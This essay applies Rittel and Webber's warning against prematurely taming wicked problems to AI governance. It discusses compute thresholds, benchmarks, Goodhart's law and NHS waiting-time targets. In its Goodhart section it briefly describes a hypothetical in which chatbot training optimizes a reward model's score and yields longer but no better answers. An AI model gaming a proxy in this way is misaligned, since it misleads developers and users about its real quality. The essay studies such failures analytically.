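# Premature taming of AI risk: compute thresholds, benchmarks and checklists as stand-ins for safety

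## What does it mean to tame a wicked problem too early?

Premature taming is the mistake of replacing a messy, disputed problem with a neater one that people know how to solve, before anyone understands the original well enough to say what the neater one leaves out. The idea comes from city planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) warned planners against it, with freeways, schools and street crime in mind. The warning now matters for artificial intelligence because governments and companies have to decide which AI models are dangerous, and danger is hard to measure, unlike several other properties of a model.

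A company that has just trained a large AI model can work out from its records whether the training run used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a second engineer with the same records should arrive at roughly the same number. But there is no agreed test for whether the model is safe enough to release. Two careful people can read the same evidence and disagree, because they worry about different harms or because one of them would accept more risk in return for the benefits.

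The European Union's AI Act shows this contrast between an exact number and the much vaguer property it stands in for. Under *Article 51*, as set out by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A model can also qualify through an evaluation of its capabilities using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the article does not list.

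### Tame and wicked problems

Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Planners, engineers and public health officials had paved the streets, piped in clean water and built the sewers, and people had broadly agreed on what they wanted from most of that work. But by the late 1960s the public was protesting against highways and urban renewal schemes that the professionals thought perfectly competent. Rittel and Webber blamed much of the trouble on planners copying the way scientists and engineers solve problems, which works only on a particular kind of problem.

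Rittel and Webber's examples of tame problems are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. Whoever works on such a problem knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. In a 1971 lecture, *On the Planning Crisis*, Rittel said that you can write a tame problem down and give it to someone who knows the field, who will eventually solve it without asking you for anything else.

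A tame problem can still be hard. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. It dates from 1859 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and it stayed open for 167 years but was tame throughout. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof found by working with the AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

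They could move that fast because experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis and put it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and four criteria for accepting such a proof had been online since November 12. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Almost all of the difficulty had been in finding a proof rather than in agreeing on what would count as one.

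A wicked problem has no fixed task and no recognisable finish. Rittel and Webber thought that nearly all public policy issues were of this kind, from where to put a freeway to how to adjust a tax rate. They gave ten properties of wicked problems, five of which matter most for understanding what a measurement can settle.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Rittel and Webber used poverty as an example. Part of the problem is low income, but incomes can be low for different reasons. If the cause is a weak economy, the remedy is economic policy. If it is a lack of skills, the remedy involves the schools, and if it is poor health, the health services. Whoever states the problem has already partly chosen the solution, which is why they wrote that "the formulation of a wicked problem is the problem!" Rittel made the same point by imagining a man locked in a room and told to plan a new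 product. He soon comes out with questions. If he decides to buy five machines, for example, he needs to know whether the third floor can carry them. Nobody could have put that on his instruction sheet without having made the plan for him.

The question of whether an AI model is safe is much the same. People who mainly fear that a model will help an amateur make a pathogen will want filters on biology questions, while those who mainly fear that it will act against its operators' wishes will want containment and monitoring. Others may be worried about jobs, which neither remedy addresses.

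A second property of wicked problems is that they have no stopping rule. A chess player is finished on finding the mate in five, but a planner can always do a bit more and stops on running out of time, money or patience. *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity* (Conklin, 2005) gives the example of a team designing a "safe car" with better protection in side impacts. The engineers strengthen the doors, which doubles the cost of each door, makes the doors heavy to open, changes the fuel mileage and requires adjustments to the suspension and brakes. The engineering doesn't determine when the car is safe, so the team makes that decision when it reaches its deadline.

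Wicked problems also have no ultimate test. A few people can check the answer to a tame problem right away, but a policy has consequences for years, and later ones may outweigh the early gains. Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody can fully appraise a solution until its repercussions have run out, and nobody can trace them all in advance. An AI model may pass every test its developer thought of and still cause harm in a use nobody tested. A first month without reported harm is some evidence that a model is safe, but weak evidence about its second year.

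Every attempt to solve a wicked problem also matters, because its effects are hard to undo. A mathematician can discard a failed attempt, and a lost chess game rarely matters to anyone outside it. But a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then cheaply remove it, and an experimental curriculum affects its pupils into adult life. This property fits some AI releases better than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, though it cannot undo what people did with it in the meantime. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies.

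The last of the five is that a wicked problem has no natural level. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, or of moral decay, or of too little opportunity, and planners cannot decide by logic alone where in the chain to step in. If they aim high, the problem becomes so general that they can hardly do anything about it, while if they aim low, they may succeed and make things worse. Rittel and Webber's example is an office that computerises an administrative process. The work gets cheaper and smoother, which makes the office harder to reorganise later. They also noticed that people tend to see problems on a level below their own. A police chief, for example, is likely to say that the police need better hardware. Somebody who builds tests for AI models would probably ask for better tests.

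Writers disagree about how sharply wicked problems differ from tame ones. Rittel told his audience that all our problems are wicked, a stronger claim than the 1973 paper makes and one that critics of the concept have not accepted. Conklin treats wickedness as a matter of degree. Putting a man on the moon had many wicked parts, but the goal stayed the same throughout, and everyone could see whether the astronauts had come home. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* treats *wicked* and *tame* as types of difficulty rather than amounts of it. The two views are reasonably compatible, since one large project can contain difficulties of both types. AI governance contains both, and its tame parts include counting operations and marking multiple-choice tests.

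### The warning

Rittel and Webber used "wicked" to mean something like "malignant" or "tricky", not as a moral term, and compared these problems to a vicious circle and a leprechaun. A sentence later, they do make a moral judgment about the planner, calling it "morally objectionable" for a planner to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame, to tame one prematurely, or to refuse to recognise that social problems are inherently wicked.

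Treating a wicked problem as tame, taming it prematurely and refusing to recognise its wickedness are separate faults, and a person can commit one without the others. An official who believes that crime is simply a shortage of police makes an honest mistake and treats a wicked problem as tame. Another official may know that crime has many causes and still commit the whole budget to patrols in the first month, before anyone has asked what patrols would miss. That is premature taming, and knowing the theory does not protect anyone from it. An official who has heard all the objections and won't admit that there is anything to argue about is refusing to recognise the wickedness. Rittel and Webber do not spell out these differences, but without something like these differences, their three phrases would mean the same thing.

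Rittel and Webber object to taming a wicked problem "prematurely", a word they would not need if taming were always wrong. Two other passages in their paper also suggest that they saw taming as something with a right and a wrong time. They write that the methods of operations research, the use of mathematics to improve decisions, become usable once somebody has tamed the problem, and they describe part of the planner's art as "not knowing too early which type of solution to apply". *Why Horst W. J. Rittel Matters* (2006), a later summary of Rittel's teaching, likewise allows that people can sometimes tame a wicked problem. But Rittel and Webber also say that social problems are never solved, only re-solved, over and over again. The natural reading of these passages together is that taming can be legitimate but does not last.

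Taming a wicked problem is premature when the people doing it do not yet know what the narrower version leaves out. They may have no remedy for what it leaves out, and they may decide to go ahead regardless, but they should be able to name it. A workable standard can't require full understanding, because on Rittel and Webber's account no one ever fully understands a wicked problem, and people learn what it is by trying to solve it. Rittel added that every consequence has consequences of its own, so a planner who insists on tracing them all will never act. Conklin warns that only studying such a problem turns into procrastination. To find out what a plan leaves out, Rittel advised asking the people it would affect, since he thought they usually knew more about this than the experts did.

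This standard is still a matter of judgement, and people will disagree about whether a given rule meets it. We should expect this, given what Rittel and Webber say about agreement on wicked problems.

### Choosing the measure is the wicked part

One passage of the 1973 paper applies to measurement directly. It concerns optimisation models, the main tool of operations research. To use one, a planner first writes the task in this form:

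*Choose x from S so that M(x) is as large as possible, while x respects the constraints C.*

Here x is a plan and S is the set of plans under consideration, which Rittel and Webber call the solution space. C is the list of limits that a plan must respect, and M is the performance measure, a formula that scores every plan. Once these are defined, the only task left is to search for the best plan. The search may be enormous and need clever mathematics and a large computer, but it is tame because a plan either has the highest score among the permitted plans or it doesn't.

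But somebody had to supply S, C and M. Rittel and Webber argue that supplying them is the wicked part of the problem, and very likely more essential than the search that follows. In Rittel's account, operations research starts after the wickedness has been removed from the problem, when someone has already decided which solutions to consider and what counts as a good one. The mathematics depends on those decisions.

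Even the constraints on a problem are choices, though they look like facts. Rittel describes a company that moves prefabricated building parts by truck. The lowest underpass in the area limits the combined height of truck and load, and an analyst would naturally put that limit into the model as a constraint. But the company could pay to raise the underpass, or fly the parts over it by helicopter. These ideas might be silly, or they might be worth the money. An analyst who treats the height limit as fixed has decided, without saying so, to accept the underpass as it is.

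The measure M hides more. Suppose a regulator wants to rank two AI models by how dangerous they are. Model A is a general-purpose system trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Model B took 5 × 10^24, a sixth as many, but its developer trained it heavily on biology, and it does better than A on a test of knowledge about pathogens. A ranks as more dangerous if M is the number of operations, and B does if M is the test score. Both rankings are arithmetically correct. The regulator can't settle which M to use by doing more arithmetic, because the choice depends on which harms matter and on how operations or test scores relate to them.

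Rittel says that each step in handling a wicked problem rests on a premise about what ought to be the case, and that a reader cannot recover those premises from the outcome alone. For example, "A is more dangerous than B" looks like a finding, and a reader cannot tell from it that someone first decided to measure danger by counting operations.

This argument shows that choosing a measure involves judgement, but not that all measures are equally bad or that a regulator would do better with none. Rittel and Webber say that people can judge solutions to wicked problems as better or worse, and the same should go for measures. The argument does rule out citing a number's precision as proof that the question behind it has an answer.

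### Churchman and the growl

Rittel's idea first appeared in print six years before the famous paper, in *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a guest editorial of about a page in the journal *Management Science*. The editorial reported on a seminar at which Rittel had proposed the term. C. West Churchman, who also taught at Berkeley, was writing for professional operations researchers, and he worried about how their work affected the managers who received it.

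Churchman described two ways of taming a wicked problem. One is to generate an aura of good feeling or consensus around it. The other, used by operations researchers, is to "carve off" a piece, find a rational and feasible solution to that piece, and leave the rest to somebody else, presumably the manager. Churchman thought "taming" was too kind a word, because only the growl is tamed. The problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites", which leaves the manager worse off than when it sounded dangerous.

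From there Churchman drew a strict principle that anyone who tries to tame part of a wicked problem, and not the whole of it, does wrong. Rittel and Webber later objected to taming too early, but this principle rules out partial taming at any time. Taken literally, it would forbid almost everything governments do, because no one has ever tamed the whole of crime or poverty. Churchman said that many management scientists would find the principle ridiculous, since their teachers had told them to take on only "feasible" problems. He added that none of those teachers could say what "feasible" meant, because defining it was a wicked problem too.

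The better reply to the principle is that honesty is enough. An analyst who tells the manager plainly that the study covers one piece of the problem, and that the rest is as dangerous as ever, has deceived nobody, and the manager can decide what to do next. Most people would probably accept this, and most technical reports contain a paragraph that discloses their limits.

Churchman suspected that the reply was weak. The analyst delivers the caveat in a sentence or two, alongside a model, a large computer program and months of expensive data collection, which must leave the impression that the analysts have dealt with most of the problem. The manager can come away with a false belief even if every word of the report is true. Churchman observed that confidence tricksters know how to deceive people in an atmosphere of complete frankness. An AI company could create a similar false impression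 by publishing two hundred pages of test results with a one-sentence caveat that tests cannot prove a model safe.

Churchman offered no evidence for this beyond what he called a "sneaking suspicion", but it is a claim about how people read, so evidence could test it. Some managers surely do read the caveat and act on it. In the end, Churchman did not insist on his strict principle. He closed by asking the profession whether its duty to "inform" managers means saying enough to be legally in the clear, or working with the manager until both understand which parts of the problem remain untamed.

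### Proxies, triggers and verdicts

The number that a regulator or a company substitutes for M is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something that matters but is hard to measure. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature is using a proxy for infection. Adopting a proxy is a way of taming a problem, and Conklin lists setting objective measures of success among six common ways to do it.

AI governance relies on three main proxies. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and lawmakers use it as a sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, the model may be. *Test scores* come from fixed sets of tasks, and developers use them as a sign of what a model can do or how it will behave once people use it. *Checklists* list steps for a developer to take, such as publishing a safety policy or hiring an auditor, and a completed checklist serves as a sign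 that the developer has the risk under control.

How people use a proxy matters at least as much as how good it is. They can use it as a *trigger*, to choose which cases to examine more closely, or as a *verdict*, where passing it counts as being safe. A doctor who orders a blood test because a patient has a fever is using the thermometer as a trigger. If the doctor sends patients home without asking anything else because they have no fever, the thermometer is being used as a verdict, and the doctor will miss infections that don't cause a fever.

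The distinction bears on Churchman's doubt about caveats. A trigger makes the caveat part of the procedure, because someone has to carry out a second step, whereas a verdict leaves it as a sentence in the report. Triggers are therefore the safer use of a doubtful measure, but less so than they first appear, because only the cases that set off the trigger get a closer look. For the rest, the trigger has worked as a verdict. A model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train falls just under the European threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it. Under Article 51, the European Commission can still classify such a model by its own decision or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can amend the threshold as the technology changes. But someone has to notice the model first, without the help of the threshold.

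## How does a measure come to replace the problem it was meant to track?

A measure usually replaces a problem gradually, without the organisation ever deciding outright that the number matters more. Somebody needs to act, so they pick a part of the problem that is easy to describe and choose a way to tell whether the work is going well. Other people then build budgets, jobs and rules on that choice. Each step may be reasonable, but people can end up working on the number instead of the problem. English hospitals went through this after 2000, when the government set strict targets for waiting times. Waits became shorter, but some hospitals and ambulance services tampered with the figures.

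### Six ways to tame a problem

Conklin describes six ways organisations tame wicked problems, one for each property he uses to recognise such problems. The most direct is to lock down the problem's definition. People pick a sub-problem they can solve, declare it to be the problem, and resist attempts to widen it. For example, a school district worried about violence might focus on installing metal detectors at every entrance. Software teams do something similar when they freeze a program's requirements.

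People can also just assert that they have solved the problem. In Conklin's example, a government answers a United Nations demand to destroy its weapons of mass destruction by announcing that it has done so. This usually takes a lot of authority. Other organisations treat a new problem as a repeat of an old one and ignore whatever doesn't fit, like generals who prepare for the last war. Some people give up on a good solution, follow orders, and hope that the organisation will fix the faults in next year's release. Others pretend that there are only a couple of options, such as, in Conklin's example, attacking Iraq or letting the terrorists take over the world.

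The remaining way is measurement. Officials who want less school violence could count the deaths and injuries on school property and agree that a count of zero means success. Conklin points out that this also locks down the definition of the problem, because whatever people measure officially becomes the problem, which leaves everything unmeasured "free to absorb the real problem". The school grounds might become peaceful while the fights move to the street outside.

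Some made-up numbers show why this is hard to spot. Suppose a school has 40 violent incidents a year on its grounds and 10 in the streets nearby. It hires guards, and the next year there are none on the grounds and 35 in the streets. The pupils are safer, because the total has fallen by 15, from 50 to 35, but the official figures, which count only incidents on the grounds, show a fall of 40. If there had been 60 incidents in the streets, the pupils would be less safe than before, and the official figures would be the same.

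Conklin believes that taming a problem appeals to people in the short run but fails in the long run, because the problem comes back in another form or the tame solution makes it worse. He offers no data for this claim, and the English hospital targets don't fit it very well.

### How an institution takes over part of a problem

*Coping, taming or solving* (Daviter, 2017) examines how governments tame wicked problems. It describes taming as the most common way of dealing with them and the one with the least theory behind it.

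The replacement starts when officials split off a fairly simple part of the problem and give it to whichever department already has usable expertise, or to a new specialist body, as governments have done by leaving monetary policy to central banks. They choose based on who could take the job on now, rather than what knowledge the whole problem would require. The body in charge then fixes its objectives and criteria for success early, so that it can concentrate on means and stop arguing about ends. People who see the problem differently drop out of the discussion, although nobody has shown that they are wrong.

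This means fewer people need to agree, everyone knows who is responsible, and the department can act quickly with tools it already has. Daviter thinks the drawbacks are almost entirely in the analysis, because once an organisation has decided what the problem is, it has little reason to keep learning about it.

Daviter's example is drug policy. A government makes drug use a crime and hands the problem to the police, who arrest a great many people. Daviter observes that soaring numbers of arrests and prisoners are little proof that anyone has solved the drug problem, and they may do damage of their own. Nobody has to choose arrests as the measure of success, because police forces count them anyway. A health ministry with the same problem would probably have counted overdoses or people in treatment. A decision about which office should do the work can therefore settle the performance measure,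 and Rittel and Webber thought choosing that measure was the wicked part of the problem.

### Why the choice is hard to undo

The choice of measure matters because a poor one is often hard to replace. Research on *path dependence* explains why. A process is path-dependent when early choices make the alternatives harder to adopt later, so the outcome depends on what happened first as well as on which option is best. Economists used the idea to explain how one technology can keep its lead over another that might have served people better, and political scientists later applied it to laws and public programmes.

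The usual explanation for why established arrangements persist has four parts. Setting something up costs money, and switching means paying again. People get better at what they practise. Doing what everyone else does is convenient. And people invest in arrangements they expect to last, which helps those arrangements last. When these forces protect a definition of a problem, the result is *lock-in*.

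All four seem to be at work in English emergency departments. Since 2004, hospitals have had to treat, admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) describes how hospitals organised themselves around this target. They introduced software that tracks each patient's wait in real time and alerts doctors, for example by changing the screen's colour after three hours. Most departments now employ staff to monitor all patients' waiting times. Managers who repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was also fined about $300 for each patient who had waited too long, compared with the average of $140 it earned for treating a patient.

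In November 2010 the government lowered the share of patients that hospitals had to deal with within four hours from 98% to 95%, but it kept the four-hour limit. Managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and colleagues that the limit was the part that mattered to them. Changing it would mean changing the software, the fines and the habits of the staff, and losing the comparison with earlier years.

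Legal definitions also help a measure replace the problem it was meant to track. A rule that fines hospitals for long waits has to define when a wait begins and ends, and hospitals then organise their work around that definition. If the government changes the definition, it changes who owes money, so somebody will have a reason to object.

A locked-in measure can still be a good one. If four hours is a sensible limit, software that enforces it is a good investment. But critics who are right that a measure is flawed still have to show that replacing it is worth the expense.

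### Goodhart's law

Even a good measure can get worse once people start to rely on it. In a 1975 paper about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first. Campbell also warned that using an indicator to make decisions distorts the social process it is supposed to monitor.

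"Goodhart's law" covers several problems, and the remedy for one may be useless against another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In each, someone wants a high value of some goal, G, but can see only a proxy, M, and so picks the cases where M is high.

**Regressional.** Suppose that the proxy is the true value plus some random error, so that M = G + E. Anyone who selects for a high M is then selecting partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error. If G and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the best guess about the true value of a case that scores m is:

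*expected G = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))*

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a case that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, with the other 2 points due, on average, to luck. If both variances are 1, the chance that the case's true value is 4 or more is about one in 400. With a noisier measure, whose error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value of that case falls to 1.

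This problem is mild because the ranking still holds. A case that scores 4 is still a better bet than one that scores 2, whose expected value is 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this the variant that seems easiest to overcome, because one can mark the score down using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting an estimate to the evidence. But this requires knowing how noisy the measure is, and the kind of noise also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses the same equation and finds that normal errors do little harm. But if huge errors are common enough and the error has a thicker tail than the goal, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value among the top scorers.

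*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of an earlier version of this classification, objects that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. That seems right about Goodhart's original wording, which describes a relationship that collapses, whereas here the score is just as accurate as it was before anyone used it. But a regulator who takes a 4 at face value still makes a mistake.

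**Extremal.** A relationship that holds for ordinary cases may not hold for extreme ones, and selecting for a high M favours extreme cases. Suppose the benefit of a drug is 10d − d², where d is the dose. Researchers try doses up to 1, find a benefit of 9 at the top dose, and fit a straight line that matches their results well. The line predicts a benefit of 90 from a dose of 10, but the actual benefit is zero. Here the researchers' model was too simple, but sometimes the world itself works differently at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its highest readings go with more damage than people would expect. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the behaviour can change sharply without any warning in the ordinary data.

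Sometimes the failure is causal, meaning that the regulator breaks the link between the measure and the problem by changing the measure directly. Grades are a decent guide to what pupils have learned, but a teacher who raises everyone's grades by hand hasn't taught them anything. This can happen even when the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI training, in which developers use a second model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be longer and better. The reward model may therefore learn to give points for length, and developers who select for its score will get longer answers that are no better.

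A measure can fail in an adversarial way because other people have their own goals and can see what the regulator is measuring. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. The regulator caused that failure by offering the reward, but a measure can also fail without one, when people know how a choice will be made and arrange for the options that suit them to score well. For example, a builder who knows that a city always takes the cheapest bid can bid low and charge for extras later.

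The variants often occur together, and all of them get worse as people optimize harder for the measure. A regulator who marks down noisy scores addresses the regressional problem but doesn't stop people from gaming the measure.

### Waiting times in the English health service

England is a good place to test this because the government pushed very hard on a few numbers and its neighbours did not. From 2001 the Department of Health gave every public health care organisation a yearly rating of zero to three stars, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score. A handful of "key targets", many of them about waiting, counted most. The government published the results to shame the poor performers and sacked some of their managers. It also kept shortening the longest permitted wait for planned hospital care, from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a British health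 economics institute.

Critics called the regime "targets and terror". Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared it to Soviet planning and argued that it rested on two assumptions: that the measured part of health care can stand for the whole, and that not too many people will game the numbers. They also borrowed a distinction between indicators that are "dials", which can be read off directly, and "tin openers", which only show an inspector where to start asking questions. Hospital death rates are tin openers, since a hospital may have a high rate simply because it takes the sickest patients. In the terms used earlier, a tin opener is a reasonable trigger but a poor basis for a verdict.

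The reported gains were large. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more patients were coming in. By March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for planned treatment in England had been waiting more than a year, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

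The ambulance target had little effect on reported response times until jobs and reputations depended on it. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The target then became part of the star ratings, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Unfortunately, the record-keeping changed too. The number of ambulances arriving at each minute should fall fairly smoothly as response times lengthen, with some noise, but in some services it spiked at eight minutes. The health inspectorate found evidence in a third of ambulance services that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others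 more than 50%.

Bevan and Hood collected similar stories from hospitals:

- Some emergency departments made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls.
- Another target required hospitals to get emergency patients from a trolley into a bed within 12 hours. Some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
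- Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government was measuring.
- One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

The eye clinic follows the same pattern as Conklin's school, with the harm shifting to the patients nobody was counting. It is also the clearest case of serious injury in Bevan and Hood's paper.

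Bevan and Hood said they didn't know how much of the improvement was real. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and most of the evidence of gaming had come out by chance. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the gap is large. Bevan and Hood still didn't want to abolish targets, because the alternatives had failed in their own ways. They wanted proper audits, unannounced visits, and some uncertainty about what the inspectors would check.

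Later studies suggest that a good deal of the improvement was real. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which had much the same health system but did not adopt the regime. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits after 2000 from the change in English waits, which should remove the effect of anything that affected both countries equally. By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only the longest tenth of waits exceed, by 55 days. The shortest waits got about a day longer.

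English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than the Scottish trend would predict, so they weren't just reordering the waiting list. Propper and colleagues found no sign that emergency care had suffered. Death rates within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, but it would be rash to credit the targets, because the English hospitals under the most pressure to meet them had neither higher nor lower death rates than the rest.

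Two other comparisons had similar results. A companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the results depended somewhat on which data were used. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), co-written by the same Bevan who had documented the gaming, compared England with Wales and also found shorter waits under the English regime.

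Propper and colleagues found some manipulation. A hospital could suspend patients from the waiting list, which stopped their clock, or remove them. For each additional percentage point of its list that was about to breach the target, a hospital suspended about 2% more patients and removed nearly 3% more. The researchers concluded that this was either good housekeeping or too small to affect the quality of care. They may be right, but they judged quality mainly by death rates among patients whom the hospitals treated. They acknowledge that someone taken off a hospital's list might never have been treated there, and so wouldn't appear in those figures.

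The strongest evidence in favour of the targets comes from emergency departments. The government imposed the four-hour rule across England all at once, so Gruber and colleagues had no region without it to use as a comparison. Instead, they studied records from 2011 to 2013, which showed a very large spike in waits at four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits well away from the limit to estimate the pattern without the target, then compared that estimate with the actual waits.

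Among the patients it affected, the target cut waits by 19 minutes, or 8%. It also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, and the extra patients received hardly any treatment there, which suggests that doctors admitted them mainly to meet the target. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by roughly 5%. But the affected patients were also 14% less likely to die within 30 days. The study assumes that doctors didn't choose healthier patients to hurry through, and the researchers checked this by comparing characteristics such as age, which were similar. The benefit varied with how much the target shortened the wait, not with how many extra patients doctors admitted, so shorter waits probably explain the fall in deaths.

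The ambulance services and the emergency departments produced the same suspicious-looking spike right at the limit. In the ambulance records, it was a sign that staff had altered the times. Much of the emergency department spike came from doctors who really were working faster, sometimes by admitting patients needlessly, and patients lived longer as a result. A spike at a target shows that people are responding to it, but finding out whether the response does any good requires checking something else, such as whether the patients survived.

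So Conklin's claim that taming fails in the long run and the popular version of Goodhart's law are both too strong. Waiting times became less accurate under heavy pressure but remained a useful measure. Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons: nearly everyone agreed that the waits were too long, hospitals knew the limits years in advance and could reorganise, and the government provided extra money.

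Another reason is probably that patients mind the waiting itself. A hospital that shortens its queue only to save the manager's job has still helped the patients who were waiting. Few proxies are like this. Using less computation to train a model makes people safer only if the model is less dangerous as a result.

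## Is AI risk a wicked problem, and does the warning depend on the answer?

Rittel and Webber warned against taming wicked problems, so a regulator who is happy with a compute threshold could reply that the warning doesn't apply because AI risk isn't wicked. Several writers on AI think it is wicked, and one thinks it is worse than wicked. Some philosophers and political scientists, though, think the idea of a "wicked problem" is too muddled to help us understand AI or any other subject.

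Both camps are partly right, because AI risk includes some questions with checkable answers and others that no evidence could settle. The warning holds either way, because its useful part does not need the word "wicked".

### The case that AI risk is wicked

In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Gruetzemacher (2018) sorted the problems of AI policy into three classes. The top class contains only the problem of what to do about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI with broad abilities that can also improve itself. The mass automation of jobs and the military use of AI are in the second class. He called the problems in these two classes "super wicked", a term Kelly Levin and colleagues proposed in 2007 for climate change. The bottom class contains problems he considered merely wicked, such as making algorithms accountable and automating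 healthcare.

A super wicked problem has four features on top of the usual ten:

- Time is running out, and the problem gets harder to solve while people wait.
- No central authority controls it. In 2018 Gruetzemacher could find no intergovernmental body devoted to safe AGI, and the private groups working on it coordinated poorly.
- The people who want to end the problem are also causing it. Anyone who buys an AI product helps to pay for a more powerful one.
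- People discount the future irrationally, taking benefits now despite strong evidence of harm later.

Gruetzemacher calls the last of these hyperbolic discounting. In one standard formula, a benefit of size A that arrives in t years is worth A / (1 + kt) today, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and someone can have $100 now or $150 in a year. They take the $100, because the $150 is worth only $75 to them today. If both payments are ten years further off, the $100 is worth about $9 and the $150 is worth $12.50, so they prefer to wait for the $150. Their preference flips as the date gets closer. A government that discounts this way could sincerely plan to restrain AI in ten years, then put it off again when the ten years were up.

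He also argues that the problems are entangled. Mass unemployment, for example, might bring in a government that abandons earlier agreements on AI safety.

Most of this seems right, but it has little to do with whether anyone can measure the risk. The four features concern deadlines, incentives and institutions. Climate change has all four and still has a fairly good measure, because scientists can track carbon dioxide in the air and know roughly how it affects temperatures. AI risk has no such measure, and the original ten properties are more relevant to why than Levin's four features, which don't explain it.

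Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, goes through each of those ten properties. Doker writes that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI, although Gruetzemacher had done so seven years earlier. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, what would make it general, and whether "artificial" covers engineered living things. People who see AGI as an engineering problem will work on the computing, while those who see it as an ethical problem will try to match its behaviour to human values. Doker concludes that fixed rules won't work and that regulators need a framework they can keep changing as they learn.

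The argument from definitions is weaker than it looks, because people can disagree about what "intelligence" means and still agree that a particular model is dangerous. Astronomers likewise disagreed about whether Pluto was a planet but agreed on where it was. Doker argues more convincingly that the way people frame AGI decides which remedies they consider, as in Rittel and Webber's example of poverty.

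*Complex Systems for AI Safety*, part of the researcher Dan Hendrycks's textbook the AI Safety Book, makes the case from complexity instead. Its exercises distinguish puzzles, problems and wicked problems. Drawing up a school timetable without clashes is a puzzle, because you have all the information at the start. A fridge that won't get cold is a problem, because someone has to find the faulty part, but fridges are well understood and somebody should be able to fix it. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem. When one university campus banned single-use water bottles, people forgot their reusable ones and bought more sugary drinks. The book classes AI safety as a wicked problem that will need continuing effort and flexible strategies.

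Complexity alone doesn't make a problem wicked. The human body is complex, yet doctors can still test whether a drug works. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), which summarises a recent review for public servants, distinguishes complexity from disagreement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, deciding how to share out hospital resources was complex, but few people disputed the goal. Rules on remote work involved a simpler system but far more disagreement.

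The online essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes the most ambitious version of the argument. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. The essay compares this to marriage and geopolitics, which people have to keep managing and never solve. Users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things from an AI system, and what they want changes. The author still wants the best alignment research possible, but doesn't expect it to solve the problem.

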